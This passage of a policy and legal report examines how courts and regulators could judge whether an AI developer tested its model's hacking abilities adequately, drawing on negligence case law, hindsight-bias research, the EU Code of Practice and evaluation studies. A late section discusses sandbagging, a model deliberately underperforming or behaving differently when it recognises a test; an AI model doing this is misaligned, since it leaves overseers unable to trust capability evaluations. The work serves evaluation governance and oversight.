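A developer could use this to excuse missing the January preprint. But Lord Justice Morris said the court should also consider knowledge that a doctor "ought reasonably to have possessed", and that depends on how easily the person could have searched for it. A hospital doctor in 1947 could not easily look through foreign journals, whereas an AI developer can search new preprints every day.

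English judges put more weight on keeping up with new knowledge in the case of a factory worker who developed cancer after mineral oil soaked his clothes every day for years. According to Brightmine's *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold (Bolts and Nuts) Ltd* (1968), an employer can follow a recognised practice unless it is clearly bad, but it must keep reasonably up to date with developing knowledge and not be too slow to apply it. An employer that knows more than most about a risk may also have to take more precautions, which could matter for a developer whose own researchers study elicitation.

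O'Leary notes that the Supreme Court justices in *Baker v Quantum*, a case about noisy knitting factories, agreed that *Stokes* was the classic statement of an employer's duty. They also had to decide how quickly an employer should act on new knowledge. The majority accepted two years from the date of knowledge, according to Jacklin (2020). UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* reports that the Court of Appeal would have allowed as little as six months.

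A grace period also makes sense for AI testing, because nobody can read, check and apply a new method on the day it appears. Two years would be far too long, though, since a developer may have replaced the model by then.

### Danger that nobody could have known about

American courts have disagreed about whether the maker of a dangerous product can defend itself by proving that the danger was unknowable when it sold the product. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982), workers sued asbestos companies over exposure going back to the 1930s. The companies said that until the 1960s, doctors thought asbestos endangered only people in textile mills, who breathed much more of the dust. The New Jersey Supreme Court assumed this was true and still refused to allow the defence.

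They thought that the companies and their customers should bear the cost of the injuries, not the workers. They also doubted that a jury could work out what scientists might have discovered in a given year, because experts in the history of science would have to speculate about it. They pointed out that the state of the art depends partly on how much an industry spends on safety research, and that a company that had spent too little should not benefit from the resulting ignorance.

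The New Jersey Supreme Court retreated from *Beshada* two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984). Carol Ann Feldman's teeth had turned grey because she took an antibiotic as a small child, between 1960 and 1963. She sued the maker of Declomycin, the drug her father said he had given her, for failing to warn doctors. The court limited *Beshada* to its own circumstances and held that a maker must warn only of dangers it knew or should have known about. But the maker has to prove that the information was not reasonably available, and courts treat the maker as an expert that keeps up with research.

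The trial judge in *Feldman* had also chosen the wrong date, considering what the company knew in 1960, when Feldman first took the drug. By November 1962 the company knew enough to propose a warning to the drug regulator, but it kept selling Declomycin without one until December 1963. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial and added that a maker that learns of a danger after a sale may have to warn people who already have the product. A court could make the same mistake with an AI model if it considered only what the developer knew on the day of release.

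*Beshada* still matters in asbestos cases. The New Jersey Supreme Court drew on its principles in *Arthur G. Whelan v. Armstrong International, Inc* (2020), a case about replacement parts. The California Supreme Court ruled the other way in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991). It allowed asbestos companies to present evidence that nobody could have known of the risk, given the best scientific knowledge available when the companies made and distributed their products.

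They also discussed a company whose own tests contradict other scientists' findings. The company might reasonably decide not to warn anyone and so escape a negligence claim, but under strict liability it would still have to pay. If that reasoning applied to AI, a developer could not use its model's low score on its own tests to dismiss published evidence that similar models were dangerous.

*Beshada* is a poor guide to a duty to test, because a developer cannot be careless for failing to use a method that nobody had invented. But the court's point about research spending applies well to AI companies, which do much of the research on eliciting capabilities themselves. If they neglect that research, the published state of the art stays low, and a court that looks only at publications would hold them to a lower standard because of their own neglect.

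### The old test and the new one

A claimant could use the July paper to argue that the March test was careless. The developer can answer with Denning's remark about spectacles, because nobody could have read the paper in March. The claimant could also argue that the developer should have tested again by late August. Denning's remark is no defence to that argument, which is about the developer's conduct in August, when the paper had been public for weeks.

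A claimant whose computer was attacked in April has to show that the March test was inadequate by March standards, and the July paper does not help prove that. A claimant attacked in October can also argue that the developer had time to retest and did not. To fine the developer for failing to retest, the AI Office would need evidence of when the developer learned of the July method and what it did next.

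The September results can still be used as evidence about March, but only to show that the model had a hidden ability and that the January method could bring it out. They do not show that a careful team would have chosen that method.

### Experiments on hindsight

People find it hard to ignore the outcome when they judge an earlier decision. Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an event more foreseeable after learning that it happened. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975) by giving people a short account of an 1814 war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asking how likely each of four outcomes had been.

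People who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57%. Fischhoff falsely told another group that the Gurkhas had won, and they put the chance of a Gurkha victory at 38%, compared with 21% among people who did not know the result. In a second experiment, he asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but the bias remained. In *Retrospective and Prospective Hindsight Bias* (2021), Chen and colleagues repeated that experiment with 890 people and found a moderately large effect.

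Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether hindsight bias affects judgments of negligence. One group decided whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Another group, acting as jurors, read the same evidence but was told that a flood had happened, and decided whether the city had been negligent not to take the precaution. Only 24% of the first group thought the risk justified the precaution, but 57% of the second found the city negligent. A third group received instructions designed to reduce the bias, and its answers did not differ significantly from the second group's.

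*Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias* (Kneer and Skoczeń, 2023) supports this finding with ten experiments involving 2,043 people. When an action had led to harm, people thought the harm had been more probable and the person who caused it more negligent.

Judges are also subject to hindsight bias. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich gave 167 American magistrate judges a description of an appeal, told each of them one of three possible results, and asked which result had been most likely. About 82% of those told that the appeal court had upheld the original ruling chose that result, compared with 28% and 40% of the judges in the two groups told of other results.

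But the same researchers reported a more encouraging result in *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight* (2011). They asked about 900 judges whether police had good enough grounds for a search. Judges who knew that the search had found evidence ruled much like those who did not. The detailed case law on searches may have helped them set that knowledge aside, and AI testing has nothing comparable.

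These experiments used short written cases, whereas a real trial gives the defence weeks to explain how things looked at the time. But the flood experiment resembles the invented case closely enough to worry a developer. A judge who knows that the model solved 36 tasks in September will find it hard to see a score of 12 as reassuring.

### Can courts correct for it?

One remedy is to split the trial, so that the jury decides whether the defendant was careless before it hears what happened. This is awkward in most negligence cases, because jurors know that nobody sues unless something has gone wrong. A regulator could hide the outcome more easily. The AI Office could give outside experts the records of several tests from the same spring, only some of which had missed an ability, and ask which tests were adequate. The experts might recognise a model because there are so few developers, but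 removing names and scores would make that harder.

Courts can also rely on standards that existed before the event. If a guide published in February recommended fine-tuning, a judge can compare the March test with the guide instead of imagining what seemed sensible at the time. This works for old techniques, but not for one from a two-month-old preprint that no guide had mentioned. The guide's standard may also have been too low.

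Dated records are the easiest remedy. They show what the testers knew and expected, so a judge does not have to rely on the testers' memories, which hindsight also distorts. The most useful record would be a forecast. Suppose the team had written in early March that fine-tuning would probably add between five and ten tasks, and explained why. A judge could then assess those reasons instead of guessing how large a gain the team should have expected.

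A developer writes its own records and could fill them with flattering forecasts. A regulator could check for this by comparing the developer's forecasts with its later results. If the forecasts were always too low, the developer should have noticed.

### Fixed weights and rising scores

The choice of date matters more for AI because a model can become more useful to an attacker without any change to its weights, as researchers find better ways to use it. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima and colleagues raised a model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7% by adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the problems.

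Davidson and colleagues (2023) reviewed many such techniques in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*. Most improved scores as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Where a technique required fine-tuning, the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of what the original training cost.

In *Roe*, the 1951 textbook made patients safer because hospitals could stop using phenol. A published elicitation method helps testers find a dangerous ability, but it also helps criminals use it. Before July, nobody in the invented case was known to be able to get the model to complete 41 tasks. The July paper therefore increased the danger as well as revealing it. That strongly supports requiring a new test but does little to justify condemning the old one.

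How the developer released the model also matters. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can retest it in August and then add safeguards or withdraw it. If the developer has published the weights, it cannot recall the copies others have downloaded, so a later test may come too late to help. It should therefore leave a larger margin for future testing methods before release.

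### What triggers a fresh assessment

The European Commission's Code of Practice deals with changing methods in several places. Even before release, it requires the safety margin to allow for "capability improvements after the time of assessment". In March, a signatory therefore had to expect that some better method would appear, though it did not have to predict the July method.

After release, Measure 7.6 requires signatories to update their report to the AI Office if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for the model's safety. The examples include:

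- a condition that the developer itself had listed as one that would undermine its case
- a material change in the model's abilities, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing time per task
- a change in how people use the model
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one
- a material improvement in the state of the art of evaluation methods.

To make an update, the signatory has to go through the full risk assessment again, although it can keep the parts that are still appropriate. If the update is due to a deliberate change to the model, the signatory must finish it before the changed model reaches the market. Otherwise, it has "a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the grounds for the update.

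Under that wording, a developer could benefit from not reading new research. The rules on post-market monitoring (the checks a developer makes after release) reduce this problem. Signatories have to gather information about what their released models can do, and one suggested method is to support outside researchers. They must also normally give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. They cannot normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. A developer that follows these rules will probably hear about an important new method fairly soon.

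Signatories also schedule lighter evaluations at trigger points they choose, such as a certain date or a wider release. They update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities have not changed, a more capable model is less than a month away, or the model is no more dangerous than one already assessed as safe. A developer might claim the first exception whenever the weights have stayed the same, but it would still have to respond to a better evaluation method, which is a separate ground for an update.

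SB 53 is much less demanding here. The duty to publish risk assessment summaries arises with a new or substantially modified model, so a new elicitation method does not trigger it. A developer could promise more in its own framework.

### Reconstructing a month

A court that wants to know what testers could have done in March needs evidence created in or before March, much of which is public. Preprint servers record when each version of a paper appeared, and this matters because later versions often add the most convincing results. Code repositories show when other people could first run a method, and archived guidance shows what official bodies recommended at the time. Other developers' safety reports from the same months show which techniques they said they used.

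The developer has to supply the rest. A court would want:

- the date and terms of each literature search, with the papers the team rejected and its reasons
- the exact version of the model, the prompts, the tools and the computing time per task
- the scores after each stage of work, which show whether they were still rising when the team stopped
- the team's forecast of how much other methods might add
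- requests for more time or money, and the managers' answers.

The Code requires some of this. Signatories must describe how they elicited the model's capabilities and include at least five random examples from each relevant evaluation. They must keep their descriptions of evaluations for at least ten years after release and include a dated list of changes in updated reports. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes record keeping and a list of changes in its template for a developer's framework (METR, 2025).

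But signatories may wait until the AI Office asks before compiling the record of their key decisions, so their explanation may include things they learned after the test. A developer could avoid suspicion of hindsight by depositing its test plan and forecast with the AI Office or an independent body before the test starts.

### Dating the January and July methods

The January method counts whichever of the four dates is used. The preprint was public when the team began testing, so holding the method against the developer isn't hindsight in itself. Hindsight comes in when a judge who knows that the preprint had exposed the model by September considers how important it looked in March, when it was one of many.

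Suppose 40 preprints on elicitation had appeared that winter and a quick trial of each took three working days. One team would have needed 120 working days to try them all, eight times as long as the March test. A fair judge would ask whether anything made the January paper stand out at the time. It concerned hacking, so the team could have found it by trying only the papers on that subject. If there were four of those, the trials would have taken 12 working days.

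If the developer first noticed the January preprint in May, the discovery would suggest that its March assessment was materially inaccurate. A signatory would then probably have to update its report, even though the method was no longer new.

The July method matters only to what the developer did from July on. If it planned to give the model a new hacking-related tool in August, it had to finish a full assessment before releasing that change. It would have no grace period in which it could ignore the July method, because it could postpone the update.

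## Whether a court could find the current level of elicitation

Once a court has chosen a date, it must still determine how well a competent team could have tested the model at that time. Nearly every reading of the developer's duty assumes that an expert could tell the court this. That would be fairly easy if good teams testing the same model got similar scores, but there may be no single level to find if their scores differ widely or keep rising as they spend more money.

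### How much the method changes the score

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. They let the models use far more tokens than usual. Tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes, so a higher limit lets it work for longer.

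Raising the token limit from the usual 1 million to 10 million added an average of 11.7 percentage points on a set of only 12 advanced mathematics problems. Raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9 points on a set of expert questions. But scores rose only 0.3 points on a medical benchmark and on a programming benchmark that testers already run with generous limits.

When the models could submit more than one answer, and a task counted as solved if any of them was right, scores rose by between 6 and 17 points on all five benchmarks where the researchers measured this. That is a sensible way to measure hacking, because an attacker can usually see whether an attempt worked and try again if it didn't. It makes less sense for medical advice, since a patient may have no way to pick out the good answer.

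The scaffold around the model can matter even more. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on five models, using 139 questions that require steps such as browsing the web and reading files. With Claude Opus 4.7, the choice of scaffold changed accuracy on the harder questions by 28 points. That figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14. One scaffold also had slightly different tools, which may explain part of the gap. The results did not support Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds.

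METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that changing the scaffold had almost no effect on a model's estimated time horizon, the length of task (in a skilled person's working time) that it can complete about half the time. METR compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models. Neither product did significantly better. When METR repeatedly resampled its results for Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code came out ahead 50.7% of the time.

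Starace and METR both used a simple scaffold called ReAct as a baseline, so the difference between their results probably comes from the tasks and models. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues also found, in leaderboard data on 18 models, that switching to the same scaffold improved some models and made others worse. So before an expert witness can say that a better scaffold adds 20 points, someone has to measure the effect on the model in question, or on one very like it.

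None of these experiments involved fine-tuning, which the team in the invented case left out, so a court would need separate evidence of how much fine-tuning usually adds.

### Whether the gains flatten

If extra effort eventually stopped raising the score, a court would have a natural stopping point. Testers from the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office seemed to find one in 2025, when they ran two models on hacking tasks. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million added almost no successes. The testers advised others to find the point of diminishing returns on a comparable model first and set the limit beyond it.

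By 2026 the same 2.5 million tokens were far too few for the best models. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit to 50 million increased the models' estimated time horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14, using a stricter measure that requires success 80% of the time. About 8% of the tasks in its collection could be solved only with 10 million tokens or more. A developer that copied the 2025 limit in 2026 would have followed official practice but missed much of its model's capability.

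McFadyen and colleagues use a formula to decide whether a score has nearly stopped rising. If *y*(*T*) is the percentage of tasks a model solves with a limit of *T* tokens, its current rate of improvement is

*g* = [*y*(*T*) − *y*(*T*/2)] / log₁₀ 2.

The paper estimates how many points a tenfold increase in tokens would add, and treats anything below one point as weak growth. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving faster than that at 50 million tokens. On a simulated attack on a company network, two of five models had levelled off. The older of the two was probably stuck, while the newer one had already completed most of the steps.

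Extra spending helps less on some other security tasks. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that a larger budget raised scores on a set of hacking exercises but did not meaningfully improve results on a test of defensive work.

The formula is hard to use on a small test. Suppose the invented team had made 300 attempts, five at each of its 60 tasks. One more success after doubling the tokens would raise the score by a third of a point, which gives a *g* of 1.1, so the team would have to continue because of a single lucky attempt. A rougher rule would work better, such as stopping when the model solves no new tasks after two doublings in a row. UK AISI is developing something similar, a "minimum informative budget" based on whether the hardest tasks a model can solve have stopped getting harder.

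A court could also find a stopping point when performance keeps rising with spending, because each gain costs more than the last. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes how each tenfold increase in computing adds roughly the same amount to a model's performance. If going from $100 to $1,000 per task adds five points, the next five points cost another $9,000. The British cost test can set a limit in such a case, but a court looking for the most a model can do would never reach one.

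A flat curve shows only that one method has stopped producing gains. The invented team could have kept doubling its tokens until its score stopped changing and still have scored about 12, even though fine-tuning with the January method would have taken the model to 36. McFadyen and colleagues similarly warn that their own results might have shown larger gains with a different scaffold. A court can use this kind of evidence to decide how long a team should have continued with a method, but not whether it should have tried another.

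### How far separate teams agree

Separate teams get similar results on simple question-and-answer tests. Epoch AI, a research group, tested eight models on a set of difficult science questions and compared its results with scores that the models' developers had reported or endorsed. The largest difference was 2.8 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

An earlier comparison went less well. Anthropic reported 65% on the same questions for a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55%. Epoch AI thought the two organizations had used different settings but could not identify the cause, because testers often did not report theirs.

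Teams agree less when a model has to work as an agent, as it does in most hacking tests. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the scaffold on a well-known programming test shifted GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported that its model's score on another test differed by 23 points between two ways of connecting to the model.

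Some of the variation comes from equipment. Anthropic has noticed that its models' pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, though it has not formally measured the effect. A developer can reserve machines for its tests, which outside evaluators can't easily do. In the 2025 joint exercise, the models ran into faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so a low score can mean that the environment was broken.

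These disagreements matter most when a score is close to the alarm level. Fifteen points on the invented test is nine tasks. If the team had scored 24 tasks, a rival evaluator could easily have put the model above the alarm level of 30, and the developer should have allowed for that. With a score of 12 tasks, an error of nine would still have left the model well below it. The gap between 12 and 36 tasks is 40 points, too large to explain as ordinary disagreement between evaluators using similar methods.

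### What the British protocol would show a court

The AI Security Institute developed its elicitation protocol so that its staff would run experiments in the same way. They start with a baseline score to compare later results with, then choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study. They also look for and fix glaring failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that might help. They report what failed as well as what worked.

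Records of failed attempts would be especially useful to a judge, who could learn little about how hard the team tried from a score of 12 out of 60 alone. Suppose the team also recorded a baseline of 7, better prompts that raised it to 11, a scaffold that raised it to 12, and three more ideas that added nothing. The judge could then see that more work on prompts would probably not have helped much, and that the team had stopped without trying fine-tuning.

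The protocol covers how to run an experiment, and the institute treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as "evolving norms". A judge could not learn from the protocol what score a good team should have reached.

Governments have since agreed on more detailed advice. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the UK and the US. It recommends that evaluators adjust their prompts and settings on one set of tasks and report the score on another, to avoid tricks that work only on the first set. It suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the tasks for the final score as a starting point. The invented team would have had only 12 to 18 tasks for its final score, so each one would have changed the result by at least five points.

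The network also wants evaluators to record every setting they tried and discarded, so that others can judge whether the test was fair. It says the level of elicitation should suit what the test is meant to measure. A developer could quote its remark that elicitation "does not always mean trying to assess the upper-bound of capabilities", but a test for dangerous hacking ability has to measure what an attacker could get out of the model.

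The document has gaps that matter for AI testing disputes. It mostly leaves tests of agents to other guides, and it leaves open whether a version of an evaluation that uses fewer resources still counts as good practice. A court would find more official agreement on what testers should record than on how much they should test.

### How much of the industry's practice is visible

Developers widely promise thorough elicitation, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists it as a shared feature of developers' safety policies. Their actual practice is harder to observe.

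In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' disclosures with the elicitation requirement in the EU Code of Practice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed some of their methods. For Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, the entry is "Not Mentioned".

All three companies that disclosed their methods gave models tools in hacking tests and allowed repeated attempts in at least some tests. OpenAI allowed 12 attempts at some hacking challenges, and Google DeepMind allowed between 10 and 50. Anthropic and OpenAI also tested "helpful-only" versions of their models, which developers train not to refuse requests. OpenAI said it used custom training, scaffolds and prompts where relevant, but did not say which it used in each test.

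A court could reasonably infer that the leading companies normally used tools and repeated attempts. It could not tell how many attempts were normal, or whether anyone fine-tuned models on hacking tasks, which is what it would most need to know in the invented case. The other five companies may have tested thoroughly without publishing the details, or may have done very little.

Academic papers would not show a court the current level of elicitation. *Frontier Lag*, which Starace cites, audited 4,766 papers and found that the median paper was 10.85 points behind the frontier on an index combining many benchmarks. An expert who relied on published evaluations would probably set the level too low.

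Companies may say more when asked directly. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, reports that five leading companies took part in the survey for the Future of Life Institute's next safety index. The AI Office can demand that companies answer such questions.

### Secret methods, deceptive models and interested experts

Some of the best methods may be trade secrets. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a developer can train a model and its scaffold to work together in a way that outsiders could not easily copy. They have not shown that this happens, but if it does, no expert from outside the company could describe the best current methods.

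The best answer is to compare the test with what likely attackers could do, as the Code's first minimum requirement already does. The AI Security Institute distinguishes attackers by their skill at elicitation, knowledge of the field and access to computing power. An official can investigate all three without knowing any company's secrets.

If tokens cost $2 per million, five attempts at each of the 60 tasks, capped at 50 million tokens each, would cost at most $30,000. A serious criminal group could pay that, so a developer could hardly call it excessive.

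This approach can still miss methods available to attackers. A hostile government may have secret methods of its own, and a company's secrets can leak, as the code behind Claude Code did. An attacker may also be able to buy access to a proprietary scaffold and use it without knowing how it works.

Sandbagging is more difficult, because a model that underperforms on purpose can make a good test look bad or a bad one look adequate. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test, and may not mention this in its reasoning. Since nobody can rule sandbagging out, a court should ask whether the testers looked for it. They could read the transcripts of failed attempts, make the test resemble ordinary use, and check whether the model failed easy hacking tasks while solving much harder programming problems.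 A team that did all this and found nothing suspicious would have a good defence, even if the model had been sandbagging.

The third difficulty is that many of the people who understand elicitation best work for developers, used to work for them, or hope to. Even an independent evaluator may depend on information from the company it is assessing. METR acknowledged that it based its conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on what OpenAI told it about elicitation.

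A court can reduce this problem by relying more on experiments than on opinions. If the developer has kept the March version of its model, each side's expert can test it and give the other side the full logs to check. Government testers can provide another opinion. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) notes that the AI Office was one of three bodies that ran the hacking tests in the 2025 exercise. The court would still need someone to judge what a careful team would have tried in March.

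### The readings side by side

The table applies each reading to the March test, using the rules on proof from the body of law behind that reading. The Commission would have the burden of proof for a fine under the AI Act under every reading.

| Reading | What the developer is compared with | Who must prove it | Verdict on the March test | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most advanced knowledge | Any method it could have found | The developer, once the victim has proved a defect and the harm it caused | Falls short | The January preprint was public |
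| Good practice | Other competent developers | The claimant | Open | Whether most of them fine-tuned before such tests |
| Data protection | Published guidance, its own policies and the tools it had | The developer | Probably falls short | Whether it recorded a good reason for not fine-tuning |
| Best efforts | A company that wanted to find the ability | Usually the claimant | Open | How hard it worked on the same model's launch scores |
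| Gross disproportion | The danger that more testing would remove | The developer | Probably falls short | How likely a missed ability is to cause serious harm |
| Due diligence | The means available, given the danger and current knowledge | Usually the state that complains | Probably falls short, and a retest was due after July | The preprint suggested that prompts could miss the ability |
| Its own promises | What it told the public | The attorney general or another claimant | Open | The exact wording of its framework |
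| Rules or an official interpreter | A written rule or official register | The regulator | None until a rule exists | Whether a rule required fine-tuning or 20 days of testing |

Company records would supply several of the deciding facts, and experiments could narrow the disagreement about what good testers can achieve. The most useful experiment would give five independent teams the same model, the same 60 tasks, 15 business days and equal budgets, without letting them see one another's work. If all five scored between 30 and 38, a court could find a current level and treat a score of 12 as a sign of poor work. If the scores were spread from 12 to 41, it would be unfair to condemn one team for a low score alone. Repeating the experiment without fine-tuning would show how much the scores depended on it.

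Developers could also pool their figures for how much fine-tuning added to earlier models' scores. A court could use even a range, such as 5 to 25 extra tasks out of 60, to judge how much reassurance a team could take from a low score obtained without fine-tuning.

A court could also use plans written before the test as evidence. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol for registering evaluations in advance and reporting the results. Two of them work at the AI Office. If developers registered how many attempts and which techniques they thought sufficient, a court could compare several companies' plans from the same month.

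The likelihood that a missed ability will cause serious harm decides the result under the British cost test, and it is the hardest of these facts to establish. Researchers would need a record of abilities that tests had missed and of what attackers then did with them. Building that record would require developers to report their own testing failures, including those that hurt nobody.
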